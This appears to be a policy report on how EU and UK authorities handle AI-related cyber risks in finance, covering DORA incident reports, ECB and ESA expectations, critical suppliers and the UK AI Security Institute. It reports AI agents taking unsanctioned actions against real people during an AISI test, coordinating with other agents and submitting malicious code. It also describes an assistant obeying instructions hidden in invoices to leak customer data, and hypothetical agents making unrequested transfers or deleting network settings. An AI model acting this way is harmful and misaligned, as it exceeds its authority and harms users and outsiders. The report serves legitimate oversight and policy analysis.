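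### Warning about a threat before it causes an incident

Firms may voluntarily notify their competent authority of a significant cyber threat if they think the threat is relevant to the financial system, their clients or other users of their services (ISO Docs, *Article 19, Reporting Of Major ICT-Related Incidents*). The authority may share the notice with the other bodies that receive incident reports.

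A threat is significant if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It could affect the firm's critical or important functions, or other financial firms, suppliers, clients or counterparts.
- It has a high probability of materialising, at this firm or at another.
- If it materialised, it could affect critical services or meet the threshold for clients and transactions or for geographical spread.

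To judge the probability, the firm considers its own vulnerabilities, what it knows about the attackers' abilities and intentions, how persistent the threat is, and incidents elsewhere. Suppose a second payment firm tests its assistant in December 2026 and finds that the assistant follows instructions hidden in invoices. The firm may struggle to show a high probability if it has no sign that anyone is trying to exploit this vulnerability. Its case is much stronger if it then finds such an invoice among its customers' uploads, or hears that a gang is sending such invoices to competitors.

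The firm can still send a notice after fixing its own assistant, because the danger to other firms counts. Such notices may be the most useful kind. If the second firm had warned the Central Bank of Ireland in December, and the Central Bank had passed the warning on, the Dublin firm might have restricted its assistant before the fraudster arrived in January.

A threat notice is shorter than an incident report and has no deadline. It includes when the firm detected the threat, what could happen, which thresholds an incident would have met, what the firm has done about it, and whether it has told anyone else. The European Commission limited the contents to avoid burdening firms that volunteer information.

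Firms still have reasons not to report a threat. A notice may reveal that the firm runs a weak system, and DORA does not guarantee that the supervisor will ignore that. Reporting also largely benefits other firms, some of them competitors. But a firm must record significant cyber threats, so the supervisor may find the threat in a later inspection anyway.

The route works less well for dangers that involve no attacker. Suppose that, during a test, a bank's AI agent tries to make a transfer nobody requested. EU law counts any circumstance that could damage systems or harm their users as a cyber threat, so the bank could send a notice. But the agent's unexpected behaviour would be hard to assess under criteria that refer to threat actors and their intent, and the bank would have little evidence of how likely it was to recur.

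### Incidents that begin at an AI supplier

The financial firm is responsible for reporting, even if it buys technology services from a supplier. Article 28 of DORA makes the firm fully responsible at all times for its duties under the regulation. It can pay the supplier to file the reports, but remains responsible if they are late or wrong.

The firm therefore needs information that perhaps only its supplier has. If the Dublin firm's assistant runs on a model from an American developer, the developer may be the first to discover that the latest version follows hidden instructions more readily than the previous one. DORA's 24 hours start when the firm becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that takes a week to tell its customers can delay every report by a week without putting any of the firms in breach.

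Article 30 sets minimum terms for contracts with technology suppliers. For AI, the most relevant require the supplier to:

- provide its help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed in advance
- cooperate fully with the firm's supervisors
- protect the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data
- state where it provides the service and processes data, and give notice before changing the location

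The contract must also specify whether the supplier can subcontract services that support critical or important functions. For those services, it must include reporting obligations and rights of inspection and audit. The supplier must tell the firm about developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service, but DORA does not set a deadline in hours. A firm with four hours to report would be wise to agree a short deadline with its supplier. It could also ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, and for access to the logs needed to reconstruct an incident. A small payment firm may struggle to get these terms from a large AI developer.

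Each firm must also keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, marking those that support critical or important functions. It must tell its authority at least once a year how many new contracts it has made and what they cover, and provide the full register on request. When an AI supplier fails, supervisors can use the registers to find other firms that depend on it. The ESAs also use them to decide which suppliers to oversee directly.

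The register is less useful when a firm buys AI indirectly. The Dublin firm might buy customer-service software from a company that rents a model from a developer, which runs it in another company's data centre. Article 29 requires firms to assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent them from monitoring an important service. If the firm knows only the software company's name, it cannot tell whether a reported flaw in a particular model affects it.

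A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers probably has no supplier for the model in DORA's sense, because nobody is providing an ongoing service. The model belongs in the firm's asset inventory but might not appear in the register. Supervisors who relied on the registers to find every user of a compromised model could therefore miss these firms, and nobody would have a contractual duty to warn the firms.

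When a failure at one supplier affects many firms, each firm must decide for itself whether it has suffered a major incident. A three-hour outage of an AI model could be major for a bank that uses it to screen every payment, but minor for one that uses it to summarise meetings. A supplier can file one combined report for several firms if the authority permits it. This saves work, but makes it even more important that the report describes how the effects differed between firms.

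### What DORA's forms leave out about AI

Firms use the same template for all three reports and fill in more of it each time, according to Springlex's *Article 1 Template for reporting ICT-related major incidents*. The initial notification describes the incident, how the firm discovered it and why it is major. The intermediate report adds the type of incident, the attacker's techniques, the affected business processes and infrastructure, and the temporary measures taken. The final report covers root causes, the resolution, costs and losses.

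The European Commission's list of required contents does not include the name or version of an AI model, the instructions the firm gave it, the tools it could use, or the output that caused the harm. Reports under the Code of Practice do have to cover the model and its outputs. A financial firm can put this information in the general description or under "any other relevant information", but nothing prompts it to do so. The Dublin firm could write that a software fault had disclosed customer data to a third party, without mentioning AI, and its initial notification might still look complete.

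The version matters because developers often update a model without changing its name. By the time the Dublin firm writes its final report in March, the January version may no longer be available for testing. Even the same version can respond differently to the same document, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the failure. On the first day, the firm should save the invoice, the full conversations and the assistant's settings, and ask its supplier to record exactly which version was running.

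Another field is for indicators of compromise, which are traces that other firms can search for, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. These help against malware that attackers reuse. But a fraudster who hides instructions in a file can reword them in seconds, which changes the file's fingerprint. Other firms would therefore learn more from a description of how the attack worked.

The root cause is also hard to state in a single line, because the leak resulted from the fraudster's invoice, the model's tendency to follow instructions in documents, and the firm's decision to let the assistant open every account. The firm fully controls only the last. The final report has to give the date the firm addressed the root cause. The firm could truthfully give 5 February, when it restricted the assistant's access, although the model may still follow instructions in hidden text. If the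 report mentioned only the invoice, the supervisor might wrongly conclude that deleting the file had solved the problem.

Without a field for AI, supervisors also cannot easily count the incidents involving it. The ESAs publish anonymised figures on major incidents every year, but to count those involving AI they would have to search the written descriptions, which mention AI only if the firm chose to include it. EBA could receive reports of similar leaks at five payment firms in five countries and not notice that all five had used the same model version.

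## What do European financial supervisors expect on AI beyond incident reports?

The largest banks in the euro area had until 31 October 2026 to send the European Central Bank (ECB) a plan for protecting themselves against attackers who use AI. The ECB did not set that deadline for smaller banks, payment firms or investment firms, but they too have a growing number of statements to read from EBA, ESMA and other bodies. Nearly all of these statements interpret laws that already applied.

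### How an expectation differs from a legal duty

A legal duty, such as DORA's requirement to report a major incident, comes from a law, and an authority can punish a firm for breaching it. A supervisory expectation is what a supervisor says it wants from firms without creating a new legal duty. The formal guidelines of EBA and ESMA fall between the two. Firms must "make every effort" to comply with them, and each national authority has two months to say whether it will apply them and, if not, why. A statement or letter does not start that procedure.

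The ECB reviews every large bank each year, scores how well it controls its risks, and sets its capital requirement. A bank that ignores an expectation, such as a letter about software updates, may not have broken any rule, but it could get a worse score, and eventually a higher capital requirement or a formal order to fix the problem.

An expectation also shows how a supervisor interprets a vague duty. DORA requires a sound system for managing technology risk but sets no deadline for installing a critical update. If a bank and its supervisor later disagree about whether two weeks was too long, a letter that called for faster updates will count against the bank.

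### When firms use AI themselves

ESMA's statement of 30 May 2024 on AI in retail investment services covers problems that DORA may miss, such as the unsuitable recommendations from the AI adviser in the previous section. ESMA holds that the firm must act in the client's best interests under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, whether the advice comes from a person or a machine.

ESMA expects senior managers to understand how their firm uses AI, and firms to test AI systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. Firms should tell clients clearly what part AI plays in a service. They should also keep records of clients' complaints about AI and of how they use it, including the data and algorithms behind decisions and any later changes. These expectations also cover general chatbots that employees use for work without permission, so a firm that has never bought an AI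 system could fall short if an adviser pastes a client's portfolio into a public chatbot.

Firms have to send these records only if a supervisor asks. After an incident, though, a dated record of changes to a model could help investigators establish when the problem began. In March 2025, ESMA also warned retail investors about asking public AI tools what to buy.

EBA has looked at whether the AI Act conflicts with banking law. The question affects almost the whole sector, since 92 percent of EU banks were using AI and the other 8 percent were testing it or discussing uses, according to EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025). In November 2025, EBA sent the European Commission its comparison of the two sets of rules. It focused on AI that assesses creditworthiness and looked in EU banking, payments and consumer credit law for counterparts to the Act's requirements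 for such systems.

EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking rules. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* gives the example of deployers, which must monitor high-risk systems, keep logs and report incidents under the Act. EBA considers that these duties complement banks' existing risk management, record-keeping and reporting of major ICT-related incidents. It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones.

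For some duties, complying with financial law counts as complying with the AI Act. For example, a bank whose internal governance meets the financial rules has met most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system. But Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks, has no such provision.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the German bank in the earlier example would need more than an ordinary DORA security test of its loan-scoring tool. Such a test might cover the servers, passwords and network around the tool without checking how the tool responds to a doctored payslip. The bank would also need evidence that the tool can cope with corrupted training data and manipulated documents, which it could gather in the same round of tests.

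EBA's finding is useful, but the comparison centred on credit decisions, so it does not settle how the rules fit together for a customer-service agent that can move money. Most of the AI Act duties in the comparison will not bind banks until December 2027. In the meantime, the ECB planned to hold workshops with selected banks on their uses of generative AI and to cooperate with EBA and the authorities that will enforce the AI Act, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody.

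### The Systemic Risk Board's warning

By the summer of 2026, supervisors were more worried about criminals using AI against banks. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, adopted a warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. It concerned the growing ability of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to find serious software flaws and exploit them very quickly.

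The ESRB is concerned about attacks that spread beyond one firm. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' summary of its position, disruption that lasts several days or hits several institutions at once could harm the wider financial system and the real economy. If one bank cannot make payments for three days, its customers suffer and some businesses may pay their staff late. The harm is wider when attackers exploit a flaw in shared software and ten banks fail together, because customers cannot simply switch to another bank and healthy banks may stop lending to any bank that might be next.

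An ESRB warning is not binding and, unlike an ESRB recommendation, does not require recipients to act or explain why they have not. The ESAs (2026) endorsed this warning on the day it was issued and invited national supervisors to take the threat into account in their work. They also noted the ESRB's call for the EU to build its own capacity, expertise and "strategic autonomy" in this area, which would require AI developers, software companies and volunteer maintainers of open-source code to take part, as well as banks.

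### What large banks had to put in their plans

On the day of the warning, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly, mainly those with assets above €30 billion. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she told them that advanced AI greatly increases the speed and scale of existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones, and that the change is permanent and not tied to any single tool.

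The letter also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026), which describes it as an order. The letter's wording is softer, with the ECB "calling on" banks to prepare a plan that "should be submitted" by the deadline. In practice, few banks would want to ignore a request from their own supervisor.

Each plan had to list concrete measures, the money and staff for them, who was responsible, and when each measure would be finished. It also had to provide information on six areas. The first four are short-term, and the last two are structural changes that take longer. Banks could choose their own measures within each area. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of what the German bank might have written, if it is large enough for the ECB to supervise directly.

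| Area | What the ECB suggests | A possible entry in the German bank's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | Identify all technology assets, including open-source components, and protect those reachable from the internet first | Start with the page where loan applicants upload documents |
| Software flaws and updates | Scan the most important systems first, prepare for more frequent updates and speed up emergency changes | Install critical updates to that page within 24 hours instead of ten days |
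| Monitoring and detection | Watch access logs and network traffic more closely | Raise an alarm if the scoring tool opens records of anyone but the current applicant |
| Governance, funding, training and suppliers | Check that budgets and staffing are sufficient and that suppliers are ready for faster updates | Hire six engineers; get the AI developer to commit to a delivery time for urgent fixes |
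| Layered defences and old technology | Assume that attackers will get in, divide up the network and replace unsupported systems | Move the scoring tool to its own part of the network; retire an old customer database by June 2028 |
| Response, recovery and information sharing | Test backups and rehearse fast, large-scale attacks | In March 2027, rehearse losing the main data centre and a cloud supplier on the same day |

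Most of this is ordinary security work done faster. A bank that had followed good practice for years could have assembled much of its plan from existing projects. Buch likewise tells banks to promptly address weaknesses that supervisors have already found, for example in inspections or the 2024 cyber-resilience stress test. An attacker with an advanced model may need only an afternoon to find a flaw that a bank has known about since then but not fixed.

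The plans were mainly about defending against AI, but they also covered banks' own models. The ECB asked banks to review how much technology risk they are willing to accept, both from models they use and from models that others use against them. It also encouraged banks to use AI for defence, provided they first assess the risks and keep people in control. These conditions matter because a tool that can find flaws in a bank's network would also be valuable to an attacker.

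Each bank sent its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, a group of ECB and national supervisors who deal with that bank all year. The team discusses the plan with the bank and follows its progress. The ECB also compares all the plans to find common problems and has promised to share its conclusions with the banks. A supervisor who reads only one plan might accept ten days as a normal time for installing a critical update, but comparing many plans can show whether other banks do it in two.

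To give banks time for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider changes to inspections, case by case, and to let some banks take longer to fix old problems in less urgent areas. This was sensible, because the same specialists often fill in the questionnaire and fix the systems. But supervisors can compare questionnaire answers directly, while banks describe their plans in their own words. The ECB will therefore lack comparable answers for five months in which it expects attacks to get worse.

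### What the ECB has found so far

In early December, Buch said that the ECB was still assessing the plans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The banks will learn from this review whether they must do more.

The ECB's ordinary annual review gives some idea of where the banks started. Of the 108 banks it covered, 92 percent had deficiencies in digital security, supplier management or technology control, according to *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026). Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores.

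The 92 percent figure covers technology in general and is unrelated to EBA's identical figure for banks that use AI. A bank with one moderate weakness counts the same as a bank with ten severe ones. The ECB published the results on 19 November, less than three weeks after the deadline for the plans, so the results cannot show whether the plans are working.

Even so, the result is bad news, because the banks had plenty of notice. DORA had applied since January 2025. In its review the year before, the ECB (2025) had told banks to work harder to fix weaknesses in cyber resilience and supplier arrangements. Yet the ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027. Individual banks may have had to raise more capital, but widespread technology weaknesses did not increase requirements for the sector as a whole. A bank's managers could conclude that slow repairs are tolerable as long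 as most competitors are slow too.

### What other financial firms should do

The payment firm in Dublin from the previous section did not get the ECB's letter. For firms like this one, the main text is the European Supervisory Authorities' statement of 31 July, which applies across the financial sector and allows other supervisors to set expectations similar to the ECB's.

The ESAs group their advice under prevention, detection and management. Much of it is about replacing periodic checks with continuous ones. An annual test of a firm's defences may not be enough, they argue, if an attacker can find a new flaw and use it at once. Other suggestions are easier to overlook:

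- Install updates on backup and disaster-recovery systems as well as the main ones, since attackers may otherwise find the old flaw there.
- Keep source code secret, because a model can search leaked code for weaknesses.
- Plan for several different systems failing at the same time.
- Prepare a way to undo an automatic update that causes trouble.

These suggestions come from an annex that creates no new requirements, so a supervisor could not penalise the Dublin firm just for skipping one. But if criminals broke into an outdated backup system, the supervisor could argue that the firm had breached DORA's general duty to manage its risks, and cite the annex to show that the danger was well known.

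The ESAs also say that firms should act in proportion to their size and risk. A small payment firm does not need the round-the-clock security centre of a global bank. But attackers choose targets partly by how weak their defences are, and AI makes it easier to try thousands of small firms. The Dublin firm may be able to save money on rehearsals and committees, but it has less reason to delay updating systems that anyone can reach from the internet.

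### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Banks rely on outside technology companies for much of their security. EconoTimes reports that these companies were involved in about 20 percent of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, and many of them are based outside the EU. EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026) lists external dependencies and emerging technologies among the main vulnerabilities of the EU's financial system.

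The ESAs decide whether a supplier is critical by considering how badly its failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much those customers depend on it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's Lead Overseer, usually the one whose sector depends on it most.

The Lead Overseer can demand information from the supplier, investigate it and inspect its premises. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could pay up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

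The overseer has less power to make the supplier fix its weaknesses. It issues recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't. The overseer can publicise a refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service, but that could hurt the firms more than the supplier, because a bank that runs its payments on one company's cloud cannot move them elsewhere in a week.

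The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, contains 19 companies. It includes IBM and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which belong to groups that develop AI models. The ESAs designated them for the services they sell to the financial sector as a whole, not specifically for their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI are not on the list.

This makes the oversight of AI uneven. The ESAs already oversee the supplier if a bank rents Google's model through Google's cloud, but not if the bank buys access directly from OpenAI. If the bank uses Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, the ESAs oversee Amazon and can make recommendations about its subcontractors, but they do not oversee Anthropic itself.

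The ESAs update the list every year and could still add an AI developer. Under DORA, indirect dependence counts, so a developer could qualify even if banks reached its models only through cloud companies. Today a bank can often switch to a competitor's model for summarising documents, which is an argument against designation. That would change if many large banks built their fraud checks or payment approvals around one model and could not switch without months of testing.

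The ESAs' 2027 examinations of critical suppliers could at least show how quickly a cloud company repairs its own systems, which no single bank can easily find out.

### Are the existing rules fast enough?

The ESAs call DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" for dealing with advanced models. The European Parliament took a similar view in its resolution of November 2025, which strongly endorsed the Commission's risk-based approach to AI in finance, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). But Parliament voted before the developments that alarmed supervisors in 2026, so its support is little evidence that the approach can handle the newest threat.

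DORA already requires banks to update software, monitor their networks, test their defences and check their suppliers. The best evidence for the supervisors' view is the ECB's finding that 92 percent of large banks have deficiencies in this kind of work, which suggests that a new law repeating the same duties would not help much. Supervisors can also change their expectations faster than legislators can change laws. Buch could ask for plans within four months, whereas proposed changes to DORA's reporting route will not reach negotiations before 2027.

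Critics think this is still too slow. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on big technology companies' slowness or carelessness in fixing flaws. The dates support the complaint. The ESRB adopted its warning in June, banks had until the end of October to submit plans, and in December they were still waiting for the ECB's conclusions. Buch did ask banks to start work immediately, but a bank that misjudged its priorities in July could have spent five months on the wrong ones.

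Some of DORA's detailed rules also suit slower attackers. Firms must scan the systems behind their critical or important functions for known flaws at least once a week, and firms that authorities select for the most realistic attack tests must undergo one at least every three years. Supervisors can ask for more. But a bank that meets the weekly minimum by scanning every Monday could miss a flaw that becomes public on Tuesday and that criminals exploit on Wednesday.

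Going faster also creates risks. The ESAs point out that defenders, unlike attackers, have to test their changes, and a faulty update can stop payments just as an attack can. Banks can make room by postponing other work. HSBC, for example, has paused nonmandatory system changes to concentrate on cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes. Supervisors need more capacity too. EBA found that national authorities had made notable progress in assessing technology risk since DORA took effect, but that they must keep investing to make supervision consistent across the EU.

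On balance, the supervisors are right that banks need to carry out their existing duties before they need new ones. Their case is weaker on suppliers. A bank that installs an update within an hour of its release may still have been exposed for the month the supplier took to write it. The ESAs can press the companies on their list to work faster but cannot order them to. With any other software company, a bank has to rely mainly on its contract until December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay.

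## What can the UK AI Security Institute ask for?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can ask a developer for early access to a model, information about it, and help when something goes wrong. The developer may decline without penalty. As of early December 2026, Parliament had not passed a law that changes this, although the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the government some power over AI developers. Operators in Britain have binding duties to report security problems to the data-protection regulator, the regulators of essential services and the financial regulators, but not to AISI.

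### A research body in the Cabinet Office

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until 22 July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (*Machinery of Government changes*, Cabinet Office, 2026). AISI's website still listed the old department in December. The move put AISI closer to the Prime Minister but gave it no new powers.

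The government has had several chances to make AISI a regulator. In October 2025, a minister who was asked in Parliament about giving it binding functions replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, included no dedicated AI bill (DLA Piper, 2026). In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

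### What developers give AISI, and what they get back

Developers give AISI access under voluntary agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, several leading companies agreed in principle to government testing before release, and in 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such memorandums record what each side intends to do and are not legally binding.

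AISI gets more access to a model than an ordinary customer does. It can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, which lets it measure what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them. In return, specialists from a group of more than 100 test the model, and the developer can fix weaknesses before release. AISI also works with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so it may know things about real attackers that a company does not. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot stop the release.

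AISI also cannot count on keeping its access. The minister for AI told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister did not explain what had put that access in doubt. By then, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

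Some of what AISI learns becomes public. In May 2026, for example, it published an estimate that the hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled in length every five months since late 2024. The minister repeated the figure in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a September statement on the summer's incidents.

A more striking result came out on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had been through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the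 network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version.

The report placed no duty on anyone, but other authorities could use it immediately. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. A bank supervisor could cite the result when a bank defends updating its software slowly, and the EU AI Office could compare it with what OpenAI says in its Model Report.

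### AISI's own incident in July

In July, AISI tested seven models, and agents acted against real people and organisations. The test is also the best-documented case of an evaluator having to decide whom to tell. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about a fifth of the time, even under these conditions.

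The behaviour began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched the records of all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers.

AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site where most of the activity took place, before it told the public. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. It published its account on Tuesday 4 August (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*), a week after it learned of the incident.

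According to the account, AISI had no real-time monitoring in place for the test and had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, though it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. In several cases, only an alert person prevented a worse outcome. AISI has since promised real-time monitoring, tighter internet controls and checks that each task is solvable. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

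Narayan told Parliament that established security practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and the others that summer. That is awkward for AISI, which advises others on testing safely. AISI announced that METR, the non-profit evaluator, would conduct an independent review, and in August the two were still deciding what it would cover.

### Should evaluators have to report?

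No reporting rule clearly covered AISI. Article 55 of the AI Act binds a model's provider, and AISI was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But AISI ran the tests and held the records, so both companies depended on it for a full account of what their models had done. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer's time to report starts running when it learns that its model was involved. An evaluator that waits a month to tell the developer can therefore delay the developer's report by a month.

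Within about a week, AISI contained the problem, warned the people affected and published a detailed account, which is roughly what a good rule would have required. But it decided for itself what to publish and when, and a less confident organisation could have kept the incident quiet. The victims might not have exposed it, because the maintainer who rejected the malicious code had no way of knowing that it came from a government laboratory.

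A legal duty could discourage small evaluators, such as university groups, from running demanding tests. It could also conflict with the confidentiality terms developers ask them to accept. Both problems are manageable if the duty covers only actions that affect people outside the test. Whatever its contract says, the evaluator would have to tell the people affected and the developer immediately, and a public authority within a few days. Unexpected behaviour that stays inside the test environment would remain a matter between the evaluator and the developer.

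AISI would need a different arrangement because it would naturally receive such reports in Britain. A review by METR is a reasonable substitute for a regulator if METR can see the raw records and publish its conclusions.

The government is also working out how it would respond if an agent caused serious harm outside a laboratory. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological risks and one to build a team for incidents involving AI agents. In October, Narayan described the response plans as first steps.

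### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change

The bill would update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, Britain's security rules for essential services. These apply to operators in transport, energy, water, health and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers, as DAC Beachcroft explains. The bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, businesses that control large electrical loads, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical.

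The bill would also widen the range of incidents that operators must report. At present, an operator has to report an incident only if it significantly affects the continuity of the service. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* says the bill would extend this to incidents that are capable of having a significant impact. Suppose an IT company uses an AI agent to maintain a hospital's network, and the agent starts deleting the settings that keep the network running. An engineer restores them before any ward loses service. The present rules would not require a report, but under the bill the IT company might have to file one.

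The company would have to submit a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The first notification, which the government's factsheet *Incident reporting* describes as "light-touch", would go to the company's regulator, with a copy to the NCSC. According to Business Quarter, technology providers could also have to notify customers of significant incidents. Shelby (2026) puts the maximum penalty at £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

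On 19 October, the government added a clause on AI to help it understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the change much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company relied on an American model, the model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier.

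Smith fairly objects that the government introduced such a broad power late, when Parliament had little time left to examine it. How far the power reaches in practice will depend on secondary legislation (the detailed rules ministers make under an act), on which the government has promised to consult industry. The clause might give AISI's experts a role in compulsory tests, but it would not make AISI a regulator.

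The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even if it becomes law by the end of the year, companies will not have to comply immediately. The government plans to introduce the duties in phases and to consult on the technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). Compliance Hub (2026) expects little practical effect before about 2028.

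### The duties that already apply

Until then, an AI operator in Britain has to look at three sets of existing rules. None of them is specific to AI.

| Who receives the report | Who must report | What triggers it | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Any organisation responsible for personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
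| The NIS regulator for the sector | Essential services and certain digital services | A significant effect on the service | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Financial regulators | Authorised financial firms | Anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know about | Immediately for the most serious matters |

The financial regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. Firms' general duty to report to them is broad but vague, because each firm must judge what a regulator would expect to be told. Payment firms have a more precise duty to report major incidents to the FCA within four hours of detecting them.

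From 18 March 2027, new FCA and PRA rules will replace some of this guesswork with set thresholds and staged reports, much like DORA's. In its December 2024 consultation, the PRA proposed that firms submit the first report within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets a threshold. As under DORA, a firm that is slow to decide could therefore report late without missing the deadline.

In May 2026, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA said in a joint statement that the hacking abilities of the most advanced models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost (Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*). The three bodies told firms to plan for these risks and reduce them. This is a supervisory expectation, like the statements that European supervisors issued that summer. A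 firm that ignored it would have more trouble explaining a later incident.

Suppose the payment firm in Dublin has a sister company in London, whose AI assistant leaks customer records in the same way. The London company must tell the ICO within 72 hours and, if the incident is major, the FCA within four hours. The NIS Regulations do not apply because they exclude financial services. Nothing requires the company to tell AISI, though AISI's researchers might be the most interested in why the assistant followed instructions in a customer's invoice.

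### The voluntary code and the NCSC

The UK government also published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The government asks developers and operators to study the threats to a system, protect its data and models, keep records, and monitor it in use. Two of the more practical requests are a published policy telling outsiders how to report a vulnerability and a tested plan for handling incidents. Companies can't be fined for ignoring the code, but following it will make most legally required reports easier to write.

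The government may not rely on voluntary codes for much longer. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government promised in the October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches caused by insecure technology. Ministers are also considering whether to put protections for autonomous AI in a forthcoming statutory code or in NCSC guidance.

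The NCSC, which is also not a regulator, advises organisations and helps victims of serious attacks. In August 2026 it published guidance on deploying AI agents securely. Someone who finds a vulnerability should normally tell the owner of the product or website first. The NCSC accepts reports about government online services when the finder cannot reach the owner.

The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency that can use unknown software flaws to spy. When the government finds a flaw, officials use what they call the equities process to decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep it secret. They say their starting point is to disclose. They will face this decision more often as AI finds more flaws. The government's two pilot projects found 1,352 flaws in its own code, which it has good reason to fix, but a test like Zero Energy may also reveal weaknesses in products that other organisations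 use.

### Is voluntary cooperation enough?

Voluntary cooperation has given AISI access that a regulator might struggle to get. Companies let it test unreleased models with the filters off, partly because AISI cannot fine them for what it finds. In the EU, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents early and may now face formal investigations, which could discourage companies from volunteering information. AISI can also start testing as soon as a developer agrees, without issuing a formal demand that the developer could challenge.

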